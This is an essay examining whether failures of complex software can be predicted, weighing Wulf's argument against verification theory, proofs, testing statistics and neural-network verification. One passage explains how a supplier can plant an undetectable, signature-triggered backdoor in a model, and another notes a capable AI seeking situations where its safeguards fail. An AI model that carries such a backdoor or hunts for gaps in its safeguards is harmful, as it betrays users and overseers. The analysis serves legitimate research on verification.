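# Whether failures in very complex computer systems can be predicted, and what trustworthiness could mean for them

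## Wulf's claim and the terms needed to judge it

Complex computer systems fail, and the people who build them often learn how only afterwards. Whether they could have known beforehand matters to several fields at once. A court that has to decide whether a manufacturer was careless will ask what the manufacturer could have foreseen. A hospital that hears a system described as trustworthy will want to know what evidence could back the word up, if nobody can list the ways in which the system might fail. (Trustworthy means deserving of reliance, as the evidence shows. People can of course trust a thing that does not deserve it.)

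In 2000 William Wulf argued that some engineered systems are so complex that nobody can predict everything they will do, and that some of what they do will be harmful. Wulf was a computer scientist at the University of Virginia and president of the National Academy of Engineering, the private body of elected engineers that advises the US government. He made the argument in two short texts, both of which began as speeches. *Great Achievements and Grand Challenges* (Wulf, 2000), an article in the Academy's quarterly, set out the claim and its ethical consequence. *Keynote Address* (Wulf, 2004) repeated the claim for a workshop on engineering ethics and added a point about testing. Neither text is a technical paper, and neither cites the mathematics it relies on.

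Wulf almost certainly gave the original speech on 22 October 2000, the date in a note to the article, although in the keynote he put it in October 1999. The issue of the National Academy of Engineering's *The Bridge* (2000) that carried the article also has a report of the annual meeting, where Wulf spoke on engineering ethics that day. The Academy's website dates the article 1 September 2000, but that can't be the actual publication date, because the same issue reports a prize ceremony of 10 December. The programme in the Academy's *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues* puts the keynote on a Tuesday 14 October, which fits 2003. Wulf had also tried out part of the argument at a dinner for computer scientists in July 2000. A rough transcript survives as Wulf (2000), in *Some Challenges for Computer Science/Engineering in the 21st Century*.

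### The argument

Put together from the article and the keynote, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A complex system has more possible states than anyone could examine. (A state, for a computer, is one complete pattern of ones and zeros in its memory.)
2. In a digital system, tests of some states tell an engineer nothing reliable about the states in between.
3. So some of the system's behaviour will go unpredicted, and some of that behaviour will do harm.
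4. Engineers know this before they build.

Wulf illustrates the numbers with his own laptop, whose memory could take on so many patterns that a universe full of computers could not have worked through them since the Big Bang. A program's designers face the same problem with the circumstances it may meet. Wulf says of their failure to anticipate them all, "Not didn't, but couldn't!"

Wulf explains only in the keynote why a sample of tests is not enough. Most physical systems are continuous, which means that a small change in input makes a small change in output. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes and then with eleven can be fairly confident about ten and a half. Strictly, the engineer also needs a bound on how steeply the output can change, which continuity alone does not provide. The bound is some number *L* such that two inputs a distance *d* apart never give outputs more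 than *L* × *d* apart. If the tests are *d* apart, every untested input between them lies within *d*/2 of a tested one, so its output can differ from a known output by at most *L* × *d*/2, a margin that shrinks as the tests get closer together.

Digital systems have no such bound. Wulf says that changing one bit of memory may radically change the meaning of what the memory represents. A payroll program that works on 28 February and on 1 March may still crash on 29 February. Many programs behave smoothly over most of their inputs, but the hardware does not guarantee this, and a tester cannot tell from the tests alone where the smooth behavior stops. Wulf concludes, "You have to test every configuration," but the number of states makes that infeasible.

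None of this shows that the unexamined states contain anything bad. A program could have more states than there are atoms and behave well in all of them. Wulf gives no separate argument that some states are harmful. He treats this as something engineers know and supports it with ordinary experience of software, including an unsourced estimate that Microsoft's Office suite contained half a million to a million bugs at any moment. It is reasonable to be confident that some unexamined states are harmful, but this is a generalisation from past products, and Wulf presents it as mathematics. He concedes that the theory of complex systems is immature, yet he calls it "very solid" that a sufficiently complex system will have properties nobody can predict in advance.

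Wulf's wording is also stronger than his argument. He insists that prediction is impossible, not just hard, and offers "intractability" as the more technical word for this. Computer scientists distinguish between the two ideas. A problem is intractable if a procedure for solving it exists but would take more time or memory than anyone could have. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure could settle every case, however long it ran. Wulf's own explanation describes intractability, because he grants that a process could consider all the implications given enough time, and says there isn't enough time. He has therefore argued only that checking states one by one would take too long. A quicker route to the same knowledge might still exist. For example, simple algebra proves that the square of every even number is even, without anyone checking each number. In the keynote, Wulf also claims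 that a new set of tools would not help, but he does not argue for this.

Wulf calls the unpredicted behaviours "emergent properties". The term more usually means behaviours of a whole that arise from the interaction of its parts and belong to none of them alone. Traffic jams are emergent in this sense, and commuters routinely predict them. So an engineer can accept that complex systems have emergent properties and still ask which of them are unpredictable.

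Wulf allows that some failures may be predictable. He complains that two writers on accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the historian Edward Tenner, both leave the impression that harder thinking would have caught the problems they describe. But he calls them partly right, and says only that the older systems they studied "may not yet have crossed the threshold" beyond which prediction is impossible. He does not say where the threshold lies or how to tell which side of it a system is on, so an engineer responsible for a railway signalling system, for example, cannot tell whether his claim applies to it.

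### The ethical question

Wulf accepts that ignorance is normally an excuse when a system does something its makers never imagined. As he summarises them, ethicists and courts have long excused engineers who could not reasonably have known the consequences of their actions. (The legal test is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the harm.) He rejects the excuse in this case, writing "But here we know!", and asks how engineers should behave.

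Wulf raises the question of who is responsible for unpredictable harm but does not answer it. He claims neither that nobody is responsible nor that an engineer who releases a complex system is guilty of whatever it later does. He reports that the profession's codes of ethics give engineers no guidance on what to do.

Wulf had sounded bleaker in the July speech, where he said he did not understand what ethical behaviour could even mean for people who "can't know" what they are doing. This is consistent with "here we know", because engineers know that some bad behaviour is coming but not which. He also explained why overdesign, an old professional habit, does not help. A bridge builder who is unsure of the loads can make the structure bigger and stronger than the calculations require, but adding more to a program may make it worse, because the additions create new ways for the parts to interact.

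Wulf thinks the question is too large for any one engineer, and he draws on an existing distinction between microethical and macroethical questions to explain why. A microethical question concerns an individual's conduct, such as whether to report a dangerous practice at work. A macroethical question concerns the responsibilities of the profession as a whole. Wulf compares the engineer's position to that of a doctor. No single doctor should decide who gets a scarce organ for transplant, so the profession has to decide, or society with the profession's guidance. Wulf adds in the keynote that once a rule exists, whether a particular doctor follows it is a microethical question again. By the same reasoning, a software engineer can decide to test more carefully, but she should not decide alone how much unpredicted behaviour the public has to put up with.

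Others had complained about the neglect of the larger questions well before Wulf. Herkert (2004), in *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies*, a paper from the same workshop, names the philosopher John Ladd, writing in 1980, among the earlier critics, and Wulf quotes Ladd too. Herkert defines the two categories a little differently from Wulf. His macroethics includes society's decisions about technology as well as the profession's collective responsibility, and his microethics includes relations inside the profession. He puts health and safety under microethics and product liability under macroethics, though a single harmful failure could raise both issues.

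Both of Wulf's texts use the restoration of the Florida Everglades as their example. Earlier generations had drained these wetlands to make room for houses and shops, and the US Army Corps of Engineers was about to try to repair the damage. Nobody could predict everything the work would cause, and leaving the wetlands alone would not have avoided the problem, because Wulf counts not acting as a choice too. He writes that whoever carries out such a project should do so knowing for certain that some consequences will be negative, perhaps disastrous.

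Wulf extends his claim beyond computers to the Everglades, which fit the rest of it a little awkwardly, because wetlands are physical and he credits physical systems with continuity. His reasons for calling the Everglades unpredictable differ from those he gives for the laptop. He says that people do not understand the wetlands, and that everything in the natural world is connected to everything else, so even a full understanding of the parts would not be enough. Those may be good reasons, but evidence about software will not settle much about wetlands.

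### Fault, failure and specification

Wulf says that some of the trouble with software does not come from "errors" in the usual sense, because the program is doing exactly what its designers specified. Reliability engineers have a vocabulary for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms meant to apply to everything from single logic gates to networks with human operators. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, meaning that the system does not do what people require of it or does something it must not do. A fault is what investigators judge to have caused the failure, such as a wrong line of code. An error comes between the fault and the failure, and is a wrong condition inside the system that may or may not show itself outside.

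The payroll program illustrates the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. The fault has been there since someone wrote the line that miscounts the days in February, and it may lie dormant for years. On 29 February it becomes active and the program computes a wrong date, which is an error. If the staff then go unpaid, that is a failure. If a later check catches the wrong date first, there is a fault and an error but no failure.

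A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail because it does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The programs that Wulf has in mind fail in the second way. In the July speech he cited a 1992 study of 50 security problems, 22 of which were in the specifications. Somebody had thought certain features essential, but a clever intruder could exploit them. A programmer can therefore show that a program meets its specification without showing that it is safe.

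All of Wulf's software examples concern programs whose rules people wrote. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from training on data. Examples include an email filter trained on millions of messages labelled as spam or not spam, and a language model, which learns to produce text from a vast body of existing text. The word "failure" still applies easily, since a filter that discards a job offer has failed. "Fault" is harder to apply, because there may be no wrong line of code, only a great many numbers set by training and perhaps an unbalanced collection of training examples. The specification often lacks detail as well, since people tend to train systems for tasks whose rules they could not write.

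### Rate, kind and instance

People who argue over whether failures are predictable may mean different things by prediction. For example, statisticians can forecast a large country's road deaths for next year fairly accurately, because the total usually changes slowly. They can also predict what kinds of crash will cause those deaths, such as cars leaving the road on bends, drivers crashing after drinking, and pedestrians being hit in the dark, but they cannot predict that a particular driver will hit a particular tree on the night of 3 March.

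The annual total is a rate prediction, which gives how often failures will happen but not how they will happen. A kind prediction specifies a type of failure that will occur, but not when or by what path. An instance prediction specifies the input or circumstance that will cause a particular failure.

Someone who can predict one of these may be unable to predict the others. A tester who has found the exact input that crashes a program can predict an instance of failure, but may have no idea how often users will type that input. The designers of a new type of reactor can identify a meltdown as a possible kind of failure long before they have any records from which to estimate its rate. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault forecasting" to mean estimating how many faults are present, how many will turn up in future and what their likely consequences are. This is mostly prediction of rates, with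 some prediction of kinds, and it doesn't require identifying the exact input that will cause a failure.

Wulf does not separate these, and his argument is not equally strong against each. If nobody can go through all the states, nobody can mark all the bad ones, so the number of states is an argument against predicting instances. When Wulf says that "we just don't know what they will be", he seems to mean kinds as well. He would need another premise for that, because one kind of failure covers an enormous number of states. A programmer who cannot say which customer record will be corrupt can still expect that one will be, and plan for it. Wulf says almost nothing about rates.

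Wulf's "here we know" is itself a prediction, though a very weak one, that something will eventually go wrong. What engineers owe the public given that knowledge depends a good deal on how much more they could find out. If a maker could have forecast how often a system would fail, or in what general way, not knowing the date of the failure is little excuse.

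## What mathematics and machine-checked proofs show

Wulf's case against prediction rests on the number of patterns a computer's memory can hold, which he greatly overestimated. In the keynote he put the number for his laptop at 10^(10^20), a one followed by a hundred billion billion zeros. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible patterns, so *n* bits can hold 2^*n*. He doesn't give the size of his memory, but a laptop of that time might have had 128 megabytes, or 2^30 bits. That allows 2^(2^30) patterns, roughly 10^(3.2 × 10^8), a one followed by about 320 million zeros. A laptop would need about 40 exabytes of memory, some 300 billion times as much, to reach the number he claimed. The exponent in Wulf's 2000 article is also far too large.

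The mistake doesn't affect whether anyone could test all the states. Wulf imagined 10^100 computers, one for each atom in the universe (the usual estimate is nearer 10^80 atoms), each testing 10^100 states a second. If they had been running since the universe began, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, they would have tested a little under 10^218 states. That would cover every state of a memory of at most 722 bits, or about 90 bytes, roughly one line of typed text.

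A program never reaches most of the patterns its memory could hold, so it may be fairer to count the paths through the program. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, count them for a very short program of 1,000 lines with a yes/no branch every ten lines. It has 2^100 possible paths, or about 10^30. Testing one path a second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Even if each test took only as long as light needs to cross a metre, testing every path would take nearly 10,000 times the age of the universe.

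### Proofs that cover every case at once

Testing every case is only one way to find out what a system will do. Take a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers. It has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3 × 10^38, so nobody could try them all. Suppose the routine adds as people do on paper, one column at a time from the right, but in binary. In each column it takes a digit from each number, *a* and *b*, and the carry *c* from the column before. It produces one digit of the answer, *s*, and a new carry, *c′*. Each of *a*, *b* and *c* is 0 or 1, so a column has only eight possible cases, and a person can check in a minute that all eight satisfy

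*a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*

The rest of the proof shows that after the routine has processed *k* columns, the number formed by the answer's digits so far, plus 2^*k* times the current carry, equals the sum of the parts of the two inputs that the routine has read. This is true at the start, when everything is zero. If it is true after *k* columns, adding 2^*k* times the equation above shows that it is also true after *k* + 1. So it is true after all 64, and the routine is right for every pair of inputs.

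Eight checks and a little algebra have replaced 2^128 tests. The routine is digital, like the rest of the laptop, and flipping one bit of an input can change the answer by 2^63. The proof still works because it doesn't depend on similar inputs having similar answers.

The same goes for the 2^100 paths. Suppose each of the hundred branches decides whether one deduction applies to a payslip, and each deduction only subtracts its own amount from the total. Someone who checks the hundred deductions one by one has then checked every combination. If the deductions affect one another, the checker has more to do, but how much more depends on how they interact and can't be worked out from the number of paths alone.

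The software engineer David Parnas had drawn the contrast between continuous and digital systems in 1985, long before Wulf, when he argued against the US missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars". Parnas also explained that engineers can check computer hardware, which has a great many states too, because it repeats the same small parts. The proof about addition is short because all 64 columns work alike. Software repeats itself much less, so a proof about a large program needs many separate arguments.

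*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes an even earlier complaint about discontinuity. It calls programs "jagged and full of holes and caverns", because changing one line, or even one bit, can ruin a program in ways nobody understands. Wulf is worried about small changes in the state of a running system, whereas this complaint is about small changes to the program itself, since a proof may not apply to the edited version.

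Tools can do some of the grouping of cases automatically. A model checker is a program that searches the states a design can reach for one that breaks the specification. Symons and Horner report that people have used model checkers to verify circuits with at least 10^50 states, too many for anyone to go through one at a time. When a design is faulty, a model checker can often supply the exact sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Engineers used model checking to find design errors in a control system meant to help buildings withstand earthquakes, including some that would have made the buildings less resistant. This is instance prediction, done with the kind of new tool that Wulf said would not help.

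### Why no method works for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, however much time is allowed. If such a procedure, *H*, existed, someone could write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. *G* then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When *G* is run on its own text, whichever answer *H* gives about *G* is wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

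Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about a program's results. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the example of checking whether a program always outputs the square of its input. No procedure can do this for every program. Given any program *P*, one can build a new program that runs *P*, discards the result, and then squares its own input. The new program computes squares if *P* stops and produces nothing if *P* doesn't. A procedure that could recognise all squaring programs would therefore also determine whether *P* stops, which Turing showed no procedure can do for every *P*. The same reasoning works for any property of the results that some programs have and others lack.

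This rules out any single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but still allows a proof about a particular program, such as the routine for addition. A tool can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know", or by accepting only programs written in a restricted style.

It can be impossible to prove whether a particular program will stop. One such program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but Kurt Gödel's work implies that nobody could prove this from those same axioms. The essay describes a version by Stefan O'Rear that is about as long as 100 to 200 lines of Python code. Few engineers will ever need to know whether such a program stops.

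Neither theorem strictly applies to a real computer, because both concern machines with unlimited memory. A laptop has a finite number of states, and if it runs undisturbed and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. Running its program until it either stops or repeats a state would therefore determine whether it stops. This makes the problem decidable for a laptop, but still intractable, because the wait could be as long as 10^(3.2 × 10^8) steps.

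Studying a program's text, which is far shorter than a list of its states, does not avoid this difficulty in the worst case. Checking a finite system from a short description of it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that such problems have no fast general solution.

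*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes a short program whose behaviour is hard to determine. The program takes an even number greater than two and looks for two prime numbers that add up to it. If it finds none, it crashes. It is about ten lines long and always finishes, but whether it can ever crash depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. According to the essay, the program is known to be safe for 32-bit numbers, but nobody knows whether it is safe for all 64-bit numbers. The essay argues that the conjecture is only how we know this program is hard, and that other programs could be just as hard without containing anything a mathematician would recognise.

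The essay also argues from this example that correctness does not decompose. The routine that tests for primes is correct and the loop around it is simple, but nobody can work out what the two do together. The essay cites a 2005 result that dividing a system into modules does not, in general, make it tractable to verify. But "in general" includes systems that no sensible engineer would build, and some programs do decompose. The addition routine decomposes perfectly into columns. People who intend to prove a program correct usually write the program and the proof together, as the essay says, and often restrict the program severely to make a proof possible. Most programs are written without any thought of proof, and the worst case matters most for those.

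### Symons and Horner's proof

Symons and Horner set out to show that no method could verify all software even if Turing's result were no obstacle. Their proof uses the word "model" as logicians do, for any mathematical structure in which a given set of axioms is true. It goes as follows:

1. A program satisfies a specification only if every model of the specification maps onto some model of the program in a way that preserves its structure.
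2. Nearly all business and scientific software has to do arithmetic, so its specification includes at least a basic set of axioms for the whole numbers, known as Robinson arithmetic.
3. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that those axioms have infinitely many models with different structures. Apart from the ordinary whole numbers, there are "non-standard" models with extra elements that nobody could reach by counting.
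4. Nobody can assume anything about the program in advance, so each model needs its own check, and each check takes at least some minimum time.
5. Infinitely many checks take infinite time, so nobody can finish verifying the program.

I would not put much weight on this, and step 4 is the main reason. 

It has the same gap as Wulf's argument, because a large number of cases does not mean that each one needs its own check. A theorem derived from axioms holds in every model of those axioms, even if there are infinitely many.

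Step 1 is also open to doubt. A referee objected that people who ask for arithmetic do not have non-standard models in mind. Symons and Horner replied that a specification may include them, and offered a second version of the proof, meant to need only the ordinary numbers. This version fails. It relies on Gödel's result that some statement *G* can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. They claim that *G* is true in some ordinary models and false in others, and they repeat the step to get infinitely many models. But *G* is either true or false of the ordinary whole numbers, so one of the two cases always needs a non-standard model.

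Real adders don't satisfy Robinson arithmetic. In Robinson arithmetic, adding one to a number never gives zero, but a 64-bit adder that discards the final carry gives zero when it adds one to its largest number. Symons and Horner acknowledge that probably nobody working on verification is pursuing the goal they prove impossible. They still conclude that existing approaches are tractable only for systems with fewer than about ten yes/no branches. Ten branches give at most 1,024 paths, which is hard to reconcile with the verified circuits of 10^50 states mentioned in the same paper.

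### Emergence and ignorance

If there is no shortcut to a program's behaviour, people have to run the program to find out what it does. The philosopher Mark Bedau used this idea to define weak emergence in 1997. On his definition, a property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but people can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. The Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, has many examples. One pattern that starts with five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and people discovered this by running it.

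Some mathematics supports the idea that simulation can be unavoidable. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains that no procedure can take substantially fewer than *n* steps to determine, for every program, whether that program will stop within *n* steps. The proof is a timed version of Turing's. But this is again a result about all programs, and individual programs can have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from one to a billion takes a billion steps, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer immediately. So when nobody has found a shortcut for predicting some behaviour, there may be none, or it may not have been discovered yet.

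Engineers can still predict weakly emergent behaviour in one sense, by running the simulation before they release the system, but they may not know what outside conditions to put into it. In *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011), Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues distinguish two sources of complexity that are relevant to this problem. Epistemic complexity, an idea they credit to the computer scientist John Rushby, comes from ignorance. The relationships between the parts are fairly fixed and people could understand them in principle, but there are too many to keep track of. Inherent complexity comes from relationships that change while the system is in use, depending on what the parts and the surroundings do.

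Sommerville and colleagues' main example of inherent complexity is a "coalition of systems", such as the trading programs of rival firms that interact on a stock market. Nobody designs the coalition as a whole, and each firm keeps its program secret and may change it without telling anyone. They conclude that it is impossible to predict such a coalition's behaviour completely, and that nobody can analyse its inherent complexity during development.

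The laptop in Wulf's argument is a case of epistemic complexity, so better tools and more effort should help with it. They help less with a coalition, because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet when the designer is working. For example, a rival firm may not have decided what its program will do next year. A trading firm could still prove that its own program will never place an order above a certain size, whatever messages it receives. But that proof would not show that the market will remain stable when thousands of small orders interact.

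### What people have proved about real software

De Millo and colleagues thought that verifying real programs was hopeless, and wrote that the verdict for a real program would never be "verified". They argued that a proof in mathematics does not convince anyone by itself. Other mathematicians read it, explain it to each other, find new versions and use the result elsewhere, and they discover mistakes as they do so. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would ever read proofs about programs, because they are so long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof.

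They were wrong on that last point. In 2009 a team in Australia announced a machine-checked proof about seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do. The proof is around 200,000 lines long and shows that about 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. As De Millo and his co-authors expected, hardly anyone will read it all. People instead rely on a much smaller program to check each step, and they can concentrate on reading the statement of what the team proved.

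Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that every verifier needs another verifier, so checking can make correctness more probable but never certain. This is true, but it applies equally to all of mathematics, and the remaining doubt can be small. A false proof gets through only if its error matches a fault in the checker. Anyone worried about this can run the proof through a second checker written by someone else.

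The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more serious difficulty in 1988. A proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but it cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do, and a program does harm or good only when a machine runs it. The first seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, worked correctly.

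CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages come with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and several ordinary compilers by compiling random C programs with different compilers and looking for results that disagreed. They found bugs in every compiler. Those in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover, and after the developers fixed them, testing for about six years of processor time found no more wrong translations. The testers kept finding bugs in the middle stages of the other compilers, where the proof had prevented them in CompCert.

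In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose makers had proved important parts correct. The bugs they found came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between the proved code and everything else.

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how such an assumption can go wrong. The example is a short program for computing factorials, written in both OCaml and Haskell. For the factorial of 30 (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 30), the Haskell version gives the correct 33-digit answer. The OCaml version gives a wrong answer with only 18 digits, because OCaml's ordinary whole numbers have a maximum size and wrap around when they pass it. Someone who assumed that whole numbers have no maximum size could prove both programs correct.

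Proof still has practical benefits. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert allowed Airbus to cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 per cent. Amazon's engineers used formal methods to find a bug in the database DynamoDB that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed. Failed proofs can be useful too. When researchers tried to verify Java's standard sorting routine with a tool called KeY, the proof failed because the routine had a real fault. They then constructed a list that made the routine crash.

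None of this answers another of De Millo and colleagues' objections, that someone has to turn an informal wish into a formal specification, and that this step can't itself be formal. The specification may also be enormous and change every week. They noted that the French national railways' payroll needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. They added that verifying a program doesn't establish what it will do outside the conditions its specification describes. They also feared that confidence in a proof would lead designers to remove safeguards, and pointed to a language for verified programs whose designers had made no special provision for run-time errors.

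### Neural networks

The specification is a bigger problem for learned systems, because nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel brightness. So people who verify neural networks usually prove something narrower. A typical proof shows that if a network labels a particular picture "pedestrian", it will give the same label to every picture whose pixels differ from that one by no more than some small amount, but it doesn't show that the label is correct.

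Even narrow properties can be hard to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether any input violates such a property is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. This means that a bad input is quick to confirm once found, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to confirm. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If we fix which units pass on their sums, the network becomes a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly, but *n* units can be on or off in up to 2^*n* combinations.

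Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 units each, from an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units, and their method avoided checking most of them. Later tools can prove narrow properties of networks with millions of parameters (the values set during training). Large language models have billions of parameters or more, and it is much less clear what anyone should try to prove about them.

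ReLU networks are continuous, unlike the systems in Wulf's argument, so there is always a limit on how steeply their output can change. But the limits that people can calculate are often too loose to be useful, and testers would also need closely spaced tests in every direction. Even for a small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, trying every combination of just two brightness levels across the 784 pixels would take 2^784 tests, or about 10^236, which is more than Wulf's universe of computers could have completed.

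A dishonest supplier can make bad inputs even harder to find. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described how to plant an undetectable backdoor in a model using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a message with a valid signature. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A customer who can only try inputs and look at outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single bad case. The result assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

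Someone who looked inside the model might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction stays hidden even from someone who can see every number in the model, but it works only for certain simple types of model and needs a different cryptographic assumption. Both constructions involve deliberate sabotage. They show that a model can pass every feasible test and still have bad inputs that only the saboteur can find, but not that honest training produces failures so well hidden. A customer who knows about the technique can still predict the kind of failure and refuse to buy from suppliers she doesn't trust.

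*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, goes much further and claims that mathematics rules out safe AI altogether. Its five arguments rest on four main assumptions: that the system is flexible enough to compute any yes/no function on a large set of inputs, that "safe" means no input leads to catastrophe, that more errors never mean less risk, and that society tolerates less risk as systems become more capable.

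One of the five is that safe systems are so rare that they take up no volume in the space of possible systems. Yao supports this with a sample of 50,000 random policies (rules for choosing outputs), of which 186, or 0.372 per cent, met the safety threshold. If safe policies took up no volume, a random sample would almost certainly have included none. The proof relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe systems being infinitely thin, but a region with an infinitely thin boundary can still have volume, just as a country has an area even though its border on a map is infinitely thin.

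Yao makes a related argument by counting functions. If exactly one function is safe, then safe functions are a vanishing fraction of all possible functions. The premise is doubtful, because most requests have many harmless answers. Rarity also matters much less than Yao suggests, because engineers do not choose systems at random. Functions that add correctly are just as rare, yet engineers build them into every laptop.

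The argument about verification is better. Yao shows that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, the counterpart of the result by Katz and colleagues for proving that no bad input exists. This result also concerns the worst case, so a designer might be able to stick to systems that are easier to check. Yao replies that worst cases are what count with very capable AI, because a system that is good at optimising may seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a fair reason not to rely on average behaviour, but it doesn't show that every capable system is hard to verify.

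Yao also claims that the barrier remains when people accept a small rate of error, such as one in a billion. But the theorem holds only for error rates below the smallest nonzero rate the system could have. For a system with *m* yes/no inputs, with every combination equally likely, that rate is one in 2^*m*. With 30 inputs it is about one in a billion, and with 100 it is about one in 10^30. So the more complex the system, the further a tolerance of one in a billion lies outside the theorem's range. At that tolerance, it is enough to establish how often bad inputs occur, without finding them or proving that there are none.

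## What testing can show about rare failures

Testers can estimate how often a system fails without understanding why. They draw a random sample of the inputs it will have to handle, run the system on them, and count the failures. If it fails on 20 inputs out of 1,000, its failure rate is probably near 2 per cent. If it doesn't fail at all, the sample still gives an upper bound on the rate.

Suppose the system fails on any one trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still believable after a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

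(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a system has passed every trial, statisticians estimate the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials, a method called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1 per cent, because a system that failed on 1 per cent of its inputs would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty.

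The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million people as in one of 3 million. The calculation also doesn't require the system to be continuous. Tests chosen at random limit how common bad inputs can be, even though Wulf was right that passing two tests guarantees nothing about an input between them. Such tests can predict the failure rate, but not which inputs will fail.

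### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, engineers can count hours of operation instead of trials. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur only about once in 10^9 flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand airliners, each flying passengers for 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to log that many hours.

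In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this and did not find one. They first considered extrapolating from the record of debugging. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to less than 0.001 after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits those figures fairly well. Extended to 23 removed bugs, it reaches the rate that a flight-control program would need, about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. But the same line implies that testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

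Systems that rarely have to act are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to see a failure that has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in ten hours of operation within 16 months of testing. A reactor's emergency shutdown system also rarely has to act, and handling 30,000 simulated emergencies without failing would be evidence that its chance of failure is at most one in 10,000 per emergency. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

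Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), but by asking what a tester should believe. Suppose she starts out regarding every possible failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for *T* hours without failing. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

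*T* / (*T* + *t*)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, she can be 99 per cent confident that the next ten will be free of failures, but only 50 per cent confident about the next 1,000. To be 50 per cent confident about the next billion hours, she would need a billion hours without a failure first. She could be more confident if she had strong reasons to trust the system before testing, but then most of her confidence would come from those reasons, and someone would have to justify them.

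### Faults that almost never appear

Edward Adams of IBM studied which faults were worth fixing in software that customers already had. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), he estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

A laboratory that ran 100 copies for a year would have about a 2 per cent chance of encountering a given one of these faults. With 10,000 customers running the program continuously, each fault would appear about twice a year. So customers will keep finding faults that the maker had no realistic chance of finding by ordinary testing.

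A program can contain many such faults and still be reliable. If it had 1,000 faults that each made a given machine fail about once in 5,000 years, that machine would fail about once in five years, and removing one fault would reduce the failure rate by only 0.1 per cent. A small number of other faults caused most of the problems, and they appeared early. Adams also pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault. For the rarest faults, a typical customer was better off waiting for a problem than installing every correction in advance.

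### Several versions of one program

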